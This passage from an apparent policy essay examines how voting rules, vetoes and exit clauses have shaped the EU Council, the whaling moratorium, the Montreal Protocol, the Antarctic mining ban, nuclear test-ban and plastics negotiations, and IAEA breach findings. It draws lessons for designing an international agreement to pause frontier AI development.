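| Rule | Members | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|
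| Weighted votes, before the Treaty of Nice | 15 | 7.8% |
| Treaty of Nice: weighted votes, half the states and 62% of the population | 25 | 3.6% |
| A reform convention's proposal: half the states and 60% of the population | 25 | 22.5% |
| The compromise of 2004: 55% of the states and 65% of the population | 25 | 10.1% |

The Treaty of Nice had three tests for a qualified majority because governments preferred different ones and ended up accepting them all. Two of the tests ruled out only 712 of the 1.2 million combinations of states that passed the third, the test of weighted votes. Drafters can therefore sometimes satisfy a hesitant state, without making decisions noticeably harder, by adding a test that is looser than those already in place.

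Removing a voting test is harder. The Treaty of Nice gave Spain and Poland 27 votes each and Germany 29, though Germany had about twice as many people as either. In 2003 Spain and Poland blocked the European Convention's proposal, which would have taken away this advantage, and the other members had to offer a compromise.

Tsebelis predicted that the EU would be unable to function under the Nice rules. The EU used them for about ten years, with up to 28 members, and kept passing laws. The count behind his prediction treats every combination of votes as equally likely, a weakness he acknowledges, whereas real governments agree much of the time.

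### How much faster is a majority vote?

In 1965 France boycotted the Council for six months, shortly before majority voting was due to apply to more subjects. The dispute ended with the Luxembourg Compromise, in which the six members promised to seek unanimous solutions when a state's very important interests were at stake. France insisted that talks should then continue until everyone agreed, but the other five disagreed. Many scholars came to believe that the compromise gave every state an informal veto and these vetoes paralysed the Council until a treaty reform in 1987.

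Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) tested this belief on directives, which are laws that set goals for each state to meet through its own legislation. It estimated how various factors affected the time taken by 1,262 directives proposed between 1974 and 1995. From 1974 to 1979, directives open to majority voting took 74% less time than those that needed unanimity. The formal rule evidently mattered, despite what France had said in 1966.

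After 1979, majority voting's speed advantage fell to 13%. Golub links this to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and fought her partners over the EU's finances. Decisions took 38% longer under unanimity and 362% longer under majority voting. The larger rise under majority voting is odd, because the other members could have outvoted Britain. They may have chosen not to, or something else may have changed around 1979.

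In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, Schulz and König (2000) found a much larger difference. They studied 5,183 proposals for binding laws made between 1984 and 1994, and controlled for the subject, the type of law and the year. Proposals that needed unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those that needed a qualified majority. The difference came mostly in the first 300 days, after which the remaining proposals had about the same chance of adoption under either rule. The median proposal took 156 days, and one on VAT exemptions took 3,626 days.

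The two sides criticised each other's samples. Schulz and König pointed out that directives make up less than a fifth of EU laws. Golub replied that many of the other laws are routine, such as yearly updates to farm prices. In *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (2008), König used the Council's agendas to check which laws were controversial enough for ministers to discuss. From 1984 to 1986 they discussed about 17% of directives and about 17% of regulations, which apply directly in every state. But from 1987 to 1993 they discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, which gives Golub some support.

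König also objected that Golub had never measured what any government wanted, including Thatcher's. He had tried to do this himself in *Divergence or convergence?* (2007) by estimating governments' positions from their parties' manifestos. Across more than 9,000 proposals from 1984 to 1999, decisions took longer when governments were further apart, and majority voting made them faster.

The number of members seems to have mattered less. Golub's first study found no slowdown after Greece, Spain and Portugal joined. Golub (2007) used different statistical methods and found that enlargement had made decisions faster. It also found again that majority voting sped them up. These results fit the prediction that how much members disagree can matter more than how many there are.

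Two later studies cast doubt on the effect of the voting rule. *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* (Häge 2012) compared subjects whose rules changed under the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 with those whose rules stayed the same. In police and criminal justice, the treaty introduced majority voting but also gave the European Parliament an equal say, so Häge could not separate the two effects. He thinks the same problem probably affected earlier research. The Parliament's new role alone more than doubled the time the Council took.

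*Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2022) examines 1,124 directives adopted between 1990 and 2019. It finds that after 2004 the voting rule had no effect on how long a directive took to pass. But the data include only directives that passed, so any proposal blocked by a veto would be missing.

Majority voting therefore probably sped up decisions, at least until the 1990s, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The evidence on output is also mixed. König and Bräuninger (1998) found that the Council adopted a higher share of proposals when it could vote by majority. But the backlog of unfinished directives that Golub measured grew by a seventh between 1986 and 1992, even though majority voting covered over 80% of new ones by 1988.

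### Why ministers rarely vote against each other

Ministers seldom use their power to outvote each other. Kleine (2008) writes in *All Roads Lead Away from Rome?* that member states "almost never vote" and look for unanimous agreement instead. This slightly overstates the pattern in recent decades, as the Council's published records suggest that between two-thirds and four-fifths of the laws open to a majority vote pass without opposing votes or abstentions. *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day* describes a norm of persuading the minority to join the majority before the vote.

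Even when every member votes in favour, majority rule can produce a different result from a unanimity rule. In the earlier example of five members starting from no limit on AI development, the member at 2 vetoes any limit of 4 or more if decisions must be unanimous. If four votes are enough, the others can adopt 5.5 without that member. It might then offer to support a limit of 5, and the others might accept because they want everyone to comply. All five would vote in favour, and the limit would be stricter than a unanimity rule allows.

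A voting rule can affect decisions even when nobody calls a vote, so a count of contested votes is a poor measure of its effect. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, compare the possibility of a vote to a nuclear deterrent, which works best if nobody ever uses it. They studied 1,616 proposals made between 1973 and 1976, when the Luxembourg Compromise had supposedly made majority voting useless. About 70% were open to a majority vote. After three weeks, the Council was adopting these nearly 30% faster than proposals that needed unanimity, and after a year 125% faster. Schulz and König, by contrast, found that the advantage disappeared after 300 days.

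A 1975 case shows how a state can escape the threat of being outvoted. The Commission proposed temporary tariff cuts on fish and farm products, and Ireland objected to several of the cuts on fish. A Commission official reported that Ireland became more flexible once it faced a vote in which it would be alone. But the Council then based the measure on a different treaty article, which required unanimity. Ireland got a 15% tariff on mackerel instead of the proposed 12%, and 12% on herring instead of 8%. The Council switched nearly all similar farm tariff proposals to the unanimity article.

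A pause agreement with several voting rules would encourage the same manoeuvre. A government that expected to lose a majority vote on an exceptional training run could argue that the run amounted to a partial end of the halt, which might need unanimity. The treaty would have to specify who settles such arguments, and by what vote.

### What Hungary got for its vetoes

Under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, Hungary used its veto under the unanimity rule more aggressively than any other recent EU government. Most of its vetoes concerned Ukraine or sanctions on Russia.

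| Date | What Hungary blocked or threatened to block | What happened before it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A full ban on Russian oil | The others exempted oil arriving by pipeline and took the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the sanctions list |
| December 2022 | An €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies | The others approved Hungary's €5.8 billion recovery plan and cut a freeze on its other EU funds from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion |
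| December 2023–February 2024 | Membership talks with Ukraine and €50 billion in aid | The Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary, and leaders promised a yearly debate on the aid |
| January–March 2025 | The renewal of existing sanctions | The Commission gave assurances on energy supplies, and the others took several people off the sanctions list |
| February–April 2026 | A €90 billion loan to Ukraine and new sanctions | Russian oil began to flow through Ukraine to Hungary again |

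The oil ban shows how much one veto can change a measure. A large majority of members supported a full embargo, as EuroProspects notes, but the final version covered only oil that came by sea. Hungary and two other landlocked states kept their pipeline supplies under an exemption with no end date. Hungary had a real difficulty, since it had few other sources of oil. But its demand to spare the church leader had nothing to do with energy, and Hungary raised it after EU leaders had agreed on the oil ban.

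In December 2023 the Commission released the €10.2 billion a day before a summit on Ukraine. It said that Hungary had reformed its courts as required, but many members of the European Parliament suspected that the money was a payment for Orbán's vote, and the Parliament later sued the Commission. At the summit Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. A few hours later he vetoed the €50 billion in aid. He gave way in February 2024 under heavy pressure, without getting the yearly veto he wanted over the aid.

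The other governments also found ways around Hungary. It had blocked more than €6 billion in refunds for weapons that members had sent to Ukraine. In 2024 the others used profits from frozen Russian assets to buy weapons, and argued that Hungary had no say because it had abstained from an earlier decision on the profits. From 2025 they issued statements on Ukraine in the name of 26 members, though these had no legal force.

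The EU renewed its main economic sanctions on Russia every time they came up during Orbán's years in office, although Hungary could have vetoed each renewal. Each deadline gave him a chance to ask for something, and he seems to have preferred repeated concessions to a final break with his partners. A halt on AI that needed unanimous renewal might survive in the same way, with exemptions added at each deadline.

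Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Later that month, with oil flowing again and Orbán still caretaker prime minister, Hungary let the loan and the new sanctions pass. Magyar promised better relations with the EU, but he had also campaigned against fast-track membership for Ukraine and proposed a referendum on it.

The election changed who could cast Hungary's veto but left the unanimity rule in place. In 2025 Slovakia held up a sanctions package for weeks because it wanted guarantees about its gas supply. Ending unanimity in foreign policy would require every member to agree. The Jacques Delors Institute adds that no leading politician dares to propose this change, because voters rejected a European constitution in 2005.

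### How Russia's money stayed frozen

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it was at Euroclear, a financial depository in Brussels. The freeze was part of sanctions that needed unanimous renewal every six months, so any one member government could have released the money by refusing to renew.

By late 2025 this risk had become urgent. The Commission wanted to lend Ukraine money backed by the assets, which would be impossible if Hungary could release them six months later. The United States was also promoting a peace plan that would have put some of the money into American-led projects, and European governments feared pressure on whichever member was most willing to cooperate.

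On 3 December the Commission proposed banning any transfer of the assets back to Russia. It used Article 122 of the EU's main operating treaty, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. It argued that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and seriously damage the EU's economy. The Council adopted the ban on 12 December, with Hungary and Slovakia against. Together they have just over 3% of the EU's population, and they were two votes short of the minimum needed to block the ban.

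The decision reversed the default, so the assets now stay frozen unless the Commission proposes lifting the ban and a qualified majority agrees. The ban has no fixed renewal date. Four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can keep the assets frozen, even if the other 23 want to release them. The rest of the sanctions still needed unanimous renewals.

Orbán called the decision unlawful, and his objection deserves some weight. The asset freeze had been a foreign policy measure for almost four years, and the majority removed Hungary's veto by reclassifying the freeze as a response to an economic emergency. If members of an AI body could reclassify decisions this easily, no state could rely on its veto. A great power would probably notice this before signing and demand tighter wording in the treaty.

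The majority also faced a de facto veto from Belgium, which feared that Russia would sue over the proposed loan and leave Belgium to cover the losses. The other governments could probably have outvoted Belgium, but they were unwilling to when the money was held there. On 19 December EU leaders dropped the asset-backed loan and agreed to borrow €90 billion against the EU budget. That required a unanimous change to the budget rules, which allowed Hungary to block the loan two months later.

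### Outvoted on refugees

In 2015 more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to seek refuge in Europe, and most arrived in Greece or Italy. On 22 September, interior ministers voted to move up to 120,000 asylum seekers from those two countries to other member states, with a quota for each state. They used a treaty article on migration emergencies that allowed a decision by qualified majority, rather than waiting for consensus. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained.

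Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, with Poland's support. They argued that the ministers had used the wrong procedure and that quotas would not solve the problem. In September 2017 the court rejected all their arguments. Even so, under this scheme and a smaller one agreed shortly before it, Hungary took none of its combined quota of 1,294 people, Slovakia took 16 of 902, and the Czech Republic took 12 of 2,691.

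The Commission then sued Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic. In April 2020 the court ruled that all three had broken EU law. The scheme had expired two and a half years earlier, so the ruling could not make them take anyone, and they paid no fine for the refusal.

Whether a state was outvoted only partly explains whether it complied. Poland had voted for the plan, but a new government took office two months later and accepted nobody. Romania had voted against it and still took several hundred people. Many states that supported the plan also missed their quotas, partly because fewer people qualified than the ministers had expected. In total, the two schemes moved about 35,000 people of an original target of 160,000.

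The outvoted governments believed the decision was about control over who could live in their countries, and their voters largely agreed. Orbán benefited politically from having the majority to oppose, and he built a referendum and much of his later campaigning around his refusal.

EU governments became more cautious afterwards. A 2024 law, again passed by majority, lets a state pay €20,000 for each asylum seeker it declines to accept, or send other help. That compromise would be hard to copy in a pause agreement, because a government can pay for asylum seekers to live somewhere else, but a payment would not make a prohibited training run safer.

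The case also shows that a slow court can favour the side that ignores it. A 90-day halt would end long before judges reached a ruling like the one in 2020. Inspectors or a small panel would have to decide within days whether a state was breaking the rules, and the other members would need a response ready.

### Why the comparison with AI has limits

Despite the failure over refugees, EU governments usually carry out laws they voted against. They have reasons to comply that members of an AI body might lack. National courts apply EU law, so a company or citizen can often enforce it against a reluctant government. The Court of Justice can also fine governments. In 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking other asylum rules. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds.

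Those funds matter a great deal to poorer members. The EU can offer money for cooperation and withhold it for breaches, as it did with Hungary. But withholding it also gives a government a reason to use its veto to win the money back. A pause agreement would have little money that the United States or China needed. It could offer access to chips, but those two countries control much of the supply chain.

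EU governments also vote on many subjects, year after year. A minister who loses on fishing quotas this month may need the same colleagues' support on farm subsidies next month. A body that voted only on AI would have fewer favours to trade, so its members would have less reason to accept losing a vote.

No EU member can defeat the union's purpose by leaving. Britain, one of its largest economies, left in 2020, and the other 27 continued to make laws together. A pause agreement would be much less likely to survive the departure of the United States or China.

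The EU's choice of subjects for majority voting is perhaps the clearest warning against using it for an AI pause. EU governments began with majority voting on trade and farming and extended it over several decades, as they came to trust each other's courts and officials. They still require unanimity for most foreign policy and nearly all military matters. The United States and China would see a halt on frontier AI as much more like a military matter than a tariff.

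## How have treaty bodies fared at stopping harmful or dangerous activities?

A body that halts AI would have to stop a profitable activity, whereas most EU laws regulate activities that governments want to continue, such as farming and trade. A few treaty organisations have tried to stop profitable activities, with more success against commercial whaling, ozone-depleting chemicals and Antarctic mining than against nuclear tests or plastic pollution. Voting rules explain part of the difference, but the successful bans also tended to cover things that most states could give up without losing much.

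### Which organisations choose unanimity

Forethought's figures on how common each voting rule is come from *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015), which covers 266 intergovernmental organisations, about 80% of those founded between 1944 and 2005. It records only the original voting rule for ordinary decisions in each organisation's highest body.

Their statistical model estimates how an organisation's purpose and founders affect the voting rule it starts with. An organisation with 15 founding members has about a 25% chance of requiring unanimity, but if it deals with security, the chance rises by 48 percentage points, to about 73%. The chance falls as the number of founders grows. Outside security and economics, it drops from about 50% with five founders to close to zero with more than 40. Banks are 76 points more likely to use weighted voting, and having a great power among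 the founders adds eight points.

Blake and Payton argue that states insist on control where their survival is at stake, but find vetoes unworkable in a large group. States whose participation is essential can also demand special terms. When bauxite producers formed an association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among the founders, and the others agreed to require unanimous decisions so that it would join. A pause agreement's subject and its need for the United States and China favour vetoes, but if it also tried to include most of the world, its size would favour majority voting.

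Blake and Payton count consensus as a form of unanimity. Gould (2016) examines consensus separately and finds that it has become more common, perhaps partly because democratic governments like to bargain out of public view. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* describes a study of founding treaties, which found that vetoes and exit clauses acted as substitutes. States that could block decisions had less need to be able to leave. Drafters of a pause agreement who deny members a veto should therefore expect demands for an easier exit.

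### Do majority rules lead to more decisions?

Four political scientists compared the output of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011 and scored how far each had replaced national vetoes with majority or weighted voting. They compared each organisation's output with its own average in earlier years, because some organisations pass hundreds of decisions a year and the Whaling Commission passes only about a dozen.

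Majority voting was associated with more decisions in the long run, but the effect was modest. Moving from the bottom quarter of the voting score to the top quarter raised the output index by 0.14, where 1 means no change. The index uses logarithms, so a rise of 0.14 does not mean 14% more decisions. After the EU extended majority voting in 2009, its index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, compared with the 0.05 the model predicted. The result was not very robust, since it lost statistical significance when the researchers stopped controlling for events that affected all organisations in the same year. In the short run, more majority voting helped organisations that already used it a lot, but not those that relied on consensus.

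Even a robust correlation between fewer vetoes and more decisions could mislead, because states choose their voting rules. Governments that expect to agree are more willing to give up their vetoes, and would probably pass more decisions under any rule. Comparing an organisation with its own past controls for differences that never change, but members may have reformed the rules just as their relations improved. Counting decisions also gives a declaration about an anniversary the same weight as a ban. A body for halting AI might make only one important decision in ten years, so the few bodies that have tried to stop something are better evidence than decision counts.

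| Activity | To start or tighten the ban | To lift the ban | Ways out for one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | Three-quarters of votes cast | Three-quarters of votes cast | Object in time, issue scientific permits, or leave |
| Making ozone-depleting chemicals | Two-thirds of votes cast, with majorities of developing and developed countries, for chemicals already listed | An amendment, followed by ratification | Leave on a year's notice |
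| Mining in Antarctica | Consensus | Every state with a vote; slightly easier from 2048 | None before about 2053 |
| Nuclear test explosions | Ratification by 44 named states | An amendment that no member votes against | Leave on six months' notice, if the treaty ever takes effect |

### The whaling moratorium

Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), the Whaling Commission can change its catch rules only with three-quarters of the votes cast. (Dippel wrongly gives two-thirds.) In July 1982 the members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight members still had whaling industries, and all of them except Spain voted against the ban. If the rule had required unanimity, any one of those seven could have blocked it. Under the three-quarters rule,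 the ban would have failed if two supporters had switched sides.

The Commission's original members were whaling nations, but any government could join, and by 1982 many without a whaling industry had done so. An AI body with open membership could change in the same way. The United States and China would foresee this before signing and might insist on closed membership or a veto.

The members presented the moratorium as a pause, setting catch limits at zero and promising to review them by 1990. But the ban has no expiry date, so it continues until three-quarters of the voters agree to change it. In 1994 the Commission approved a scientific method for setting safe catch limits. Whaling countries had expected this to lead to a resumption of whaling. According to Whale and Dolphin Conservation (2013), a campaign group, the Commission never formally added the method to its binding rules.

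The International Whaling Commission's reviews of its whale sanctuaries have had just as little effect. *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) provides for a review of the Southern Ocean Sanctuary every ten years. Members completed reviews in 2004 and 2016, and the sanctuary is still in place. In 2002 they agreed to keep the Indian Ocean sanctuary without discussing when to review it again. A promise to review an AI halt would therefore give a hesitant government much less protection than an expiry date.

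In 2018 Japan asked the International Whaling Commission to allow commercial whaling again and lost by 27 votes to 41, according to the campaign group Earth Island Institute. Japan needed 51 of those 68 votes, so any 18 of the voting members could have kept the ban. At the Commission's latest meeting, which ended on 2 October 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that could have opened the way to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, withdrew it on the last day.

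The three-quarters rule also blocked a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary at that meeting. The proposal, first put forward in the late 1990s, fell four votes short, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). Finland and Luxembourg supported it but had not sent delegates. The opponents had too few votes to lift the existing ban but enough to prevent another one, as veto player theory predicts for a body with a high threshold.

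### Ways round the ban

The convention lets any member opt out of a new rule by objecting within 90 days. If one does, the others get at least another 90 days to object, so a hesitant government can wait to see who else refuses. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru all objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and has whaled commercially under it since 1993. It now kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to the campaign group EIA.

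Members may also issue permits to kill whales for research, without asking the Commission. Japan began doing this in the Southern Ocean soon after it withdrew its objection, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that this programme was not for scientific research. Japan designed a new programme and was hunting there again the following year. The equivalent in a pause agreement would be a government approving its own companies' exceptional training runs as safety research.

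Iceland found a third way round the ban. According to EIA, it left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation stating that it did not accept the moratorium. The members readmitted it by a margin of one vote. Because readmission needed only a simple majority, Iceland got much the same result as an exemption, for which it could never have won the required three-quarters of votes.

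Finally, a member can leave. Japan gave notice after its defeat in 2018 and left in June 2019. It now hunts whales commercially in its own waters, but it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer claim a research permit under the convention. Whales there may therefore be safer because the ban's main opponent left.

According to the Animal Welfare Institute (2018), Japan, Norway and Iceland killed 38,539 whales between 1986 and 2018. That is about 1,200 a year, compared with well over 60,000 a year in the early 1960s. The right to object probably helped keep whaling countries in the Commission, and the ban still protected most whales. An AI halt with the same right would work much less well, because a single dangerous training run allowed by one state could defeat the purpose of the halt, whereas the other whales remain safe when Norway kills 500.

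### Would whaling have ended anyway?

Commercial whaling was already in decline when the Commission voted to ban it. Fewer whales were left to catch, consumers had lost interest, and some national fleets had stopped (Mongabay, 2026). The Commission also has no power to enforce its decisions. The best evidence that other causes mattered is that the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, even though it had objected to the ban and so was never bound by it.

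The vote probably still made a difference, because it gave the United States a rule to enforce with its threats and stopped whaling industries in countries that had voted against the moratorium, such as Brazil and South Korea. The voting rule's clearest effect came in 2006, when Japan's side won a simple majority for a declaration against the moratorium. Under simple majority voting, the ban might not have lasted twenty-five years.

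A locked-in ban can also prevent a useful compromise. In 2010 members considered a plan to accept some whaling for ten years in return for much smaller catches. It might have saved more whales than the status quo, but the talks collapsed. Opponents of whaling did not want to legitimise it, and the whaling countries found the proposed catches too small. Supporters of an AI halt could face the same choice if a country ignoring it offered to accept a looser limit.

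The whaling industry was small and shrinking by 1982, while the AI industry is large and growing. A majority made up of states without AI companies might readily vote for a halt, just as landlocked countries can vote on whaling, but it would have much more trouble making the halt work.

### A vote that nobody has needed

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. They first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries. The new limit binds every member, normally six months after formal notice. Members that voted against it cannot exempt themselves by objecting, as members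 of the whaling treaty can.

If all 198 members vote, any 67 can block a decision by denying it a two-thirds majority. Nearly 150 members are developing countries, and blocking a decision under their separate test would take about 75 of their votes, so that test adds nothing. But about 25 of the 50 or so developed countries can block a decision by themselves. The double majority therefore mainly protects whichever group is smaller. Members adopted it in 1990, when few developing countries had joined, to replace a test based on shares of world consumption that favoured rich countries.

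The effect would be more extreme in a pause agreement that gave the leading AI states their own group. If the group included only the United States and China, a majority would require both votes, so each would have a veto.

The members of the Montreal Protocol have never used this vote. They have repeatedly tightened the treaty by consensus instead. In 1987 they planned to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward from 2000 to 1996. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, as it did in the EU. But no government has been outvoted, so the record doesn't show whether an outvoted great power would have complied.

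Other causes probably mattered more than the voting rule:

- Companies could make substitutes. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop, and it had replacements to sell.
- Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and money from a fund that has since received several billion dollars.
- Members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers.
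- Scientists can detect cheating in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

Governments have no comparable substitute for frontier AI, and no instrument that can detect a secret training run from the other side of the world. The trade rule has the closest parallel, because countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement. Such a refusal would put more pressure on small states than on the United States or China.

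Montreal's adjustment procedure would still be useful in a pause agreement. Better algorithms would keep weakening the agreement's limit on computing power, and a qualified majority could lower that limit for everyone within months. But states accepted that power only for chemicals they had already agreed to control. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Drafters could likewise let a majority adjust the size of permitted training runs, but require every state's consent before restricting a new kind of research.

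### The Antarctic mining ban

The ban on mining in Antarctica began when two countries vetoed an agreement that would have allowed it. The states that govern the continent by treaty finished the agreement in 1988, with strict conditions on mining. It could not take effect unless certain countries ratified it, including those with territorial claims. In 1989 two of these, Australia and France, refused and called for a complete ban. The other states joined them in 1991 in agreeing to the Madrid Protocol, which forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban took effect in 1998.

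The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. Until then, removing it takes the agreement of every state with a vote in the Antarctic Treaty system. From 2048, any of these states can call a conference to review it. A change would need a majority of the protocol's members, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. It would then need ratification by three-quarters of the states with a vote, including all of those 26. Even then, the ban would stay in force until binding rules for mining were ready.

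Those rules still give each of the 26 states a veto over lifting the ban, but the United States insisted on an exit clause. If a conference approves a change that has not taken effect within three years, any member can give notice that it is leaving, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. No state could leave this way before about 2053. A minority could therefore keep the ban legally in force, but could not stop other states from eventually leaving it.

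The Antarctic mining ban is the most durable of these bans on paper, but also the least tested. Nobody has found a deposit in Antarctica that would be worth mining under the ice and so far from any port, so governments gave up an industry that did not exist. The best time to agree a strict AI halt might likewise have been before companies had spent heavily on frontier models, though drafters could still ban techniques that nobody uses yet.

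When an activity is allowed by default, a consensus rule lets any member block limits on it. This has happened at another Antarctic body, the commission that manages fishing around the continent, which needs consensus to create a marine reserve. It last created a large one in 2016, in the Ross Sea, and China and Russia have blocked others since. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that governments left the commission's October 2026 meeting without new reserves or revised fishing rules.

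The fishing commission also lost one of its protections because the rule had an expiry date. The rule spread the catch of krill, small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, over several areas so that boats would not take it all from the same feeding grounds. In 2024 the members could not agree to renew it, and it lapsed. The overall catch limit had no expiry date and stayed in force. In 2025 the fleet reached that limit early, after concentrating its fishing in fewer places. Many of the same governments sit in both Antarctic bodies, and the need for consensus protects the mining ban but also prevents new limits on fishing.

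### Arms talks that never start

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members and takes every decision by consensus, including what to discuss each year. It has not completed a treaty since 1996. That August, India blocked the text of a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

Since then the Conference has mostly failed to agree even on a programme of work. Many members want to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan has blocked the negotiations because a ban would preserve India's larger stockpile. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme, but Pakistan then prevented them from carrying it out. Vetoes over procedure can therefore do as much damage as vetoes over the final decision. A body that halts AI should at least be able to investigate a danger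 and put it on the agenda without every member's consent.

But consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the Conference used the same rule when it completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The great powers were getting on unusually well then, just after the Cold War. Their relations later got worse while the rule stayed the same, much as in the Security Council.

States that wanted to go further have moved negotiations to forums that decide by vote. In 2017 a UN conference voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part and none has joined, so the treaty doesn't bind any of them. An AI pause adopted over the objections of the United States and China might not bind them either.

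### Forty-four signatures for the test ban

Supporters of the test-ban treaty got around India's veto in Geneva by taking the treaty to the General Assembly. But the text gives India another veto, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. Those states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Russia, China and Britain wanted the list to be long enough to include India, Pakistan and Israel.

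The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them holds a veto. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 10%. At 99% each, it would be 64%. By the end of 2025 nearly 180 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, pointing out that the United States had never ratified.

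The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, had a much easier rule for entering into force. It required ratification by Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France stayed out until 1992. Drafters of a pause agreement could copy that rule by naming only the states without which a halt would be pointless and requiring a set number of any others.

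Most nuclear powers have stopped testing anyway. Between the treaty's adoption in 1996 and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all stopped by the time the treaty opened for signature, having carried out more than 2,000 tests between them. These five have kept to the halt without a binding treaty, but they were able to stop because they had already learned most of what they wanted to know from those tests and could use computer simulations instead.

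The treaty's supporters also built its monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But they can't use the treaty's on-site inspections, which need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council that won't exist until the treaty is in force. States negotiating a pause agreement could similarly start sharing chip records and incident reports before settling who holds a veto.

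### The plastics negotiations

In March 2022 governments agreed to write a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if delegates couldn't reach consensus. Saudi Arabia, Russia and others objected to that rule, and the argument took up about two of the five days of a 2023 session in Paris. Delegates ended it by recording that they disagreed. This left the voting rule in doubt, so in practice the talks needed consensus.

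The main dispute in the plastics treaty talks was whether to limit production or only manage the waste. At the session in Busan in late 2024, which was supposed to be the last, more than 100 countries backed a proposal for a target to cut production. Oil producers rejected it, and the session ended without a treaty. Another session, in Geneva in August 2025, also ended without one. In February 2026, more than a year past their deadline, governments met for a day to elect a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile.

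A vote might not have saved the talks. About 170 countries took part in Busan, so a two-thirds majority would have required about 114 votes. Supporters of a production target might have fallen slightly short, or won with a weaker proposal. Oil producers could also have refused to ratify the result. But a credible threat of a vote would have made waiting riskier for them.

The ozone and plastics negotiators both worked by consensus in practice, so the rule alone does not explain why only the ozone negotiators succeeded. Chemical companies could replace CFCs with another product and keep making money. Oil producers have no similar replacement for plastic, and many expect plastic to support demand for oil as cars go electric. AI companies have even less reason to welcome a halt, because frontier models are the product they have promised their investors.

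### Finding a state in breach by majority vote

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can find a state in breach without that state's consent. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22. Most decisions, including findings of breach, need only a simple majority of the votes cast, and nobody has a veto.

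| Date | State | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| September 2005 | Iran | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| June 2011 | Syria | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| June 2025 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 11 |

A unanimity rule would have blocked all of these findings. China voted against the first, and both China and Russia voted against the last two. How the Board counts abstentions also matters. If a finding had needed votes from more than half of all 35 members, the one on Syria would have failed by one vote. If it had needed two-thirds of them, only the one on North Korea would have passed.

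Even a body that decides by simple majority can be slow. Inspectors reported in 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board did not find it in breach until September 2005, because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate. The Board is made up of governments, not impartial judges, and it can be inconsistent too. In 2004 it expressed serious concern about secret enrichment experiments in South Korea, an American ally, but did not formally find the country in breach. The difference may be justified, because the amounts of material were tiny and South Korea had reported the experiments itself.

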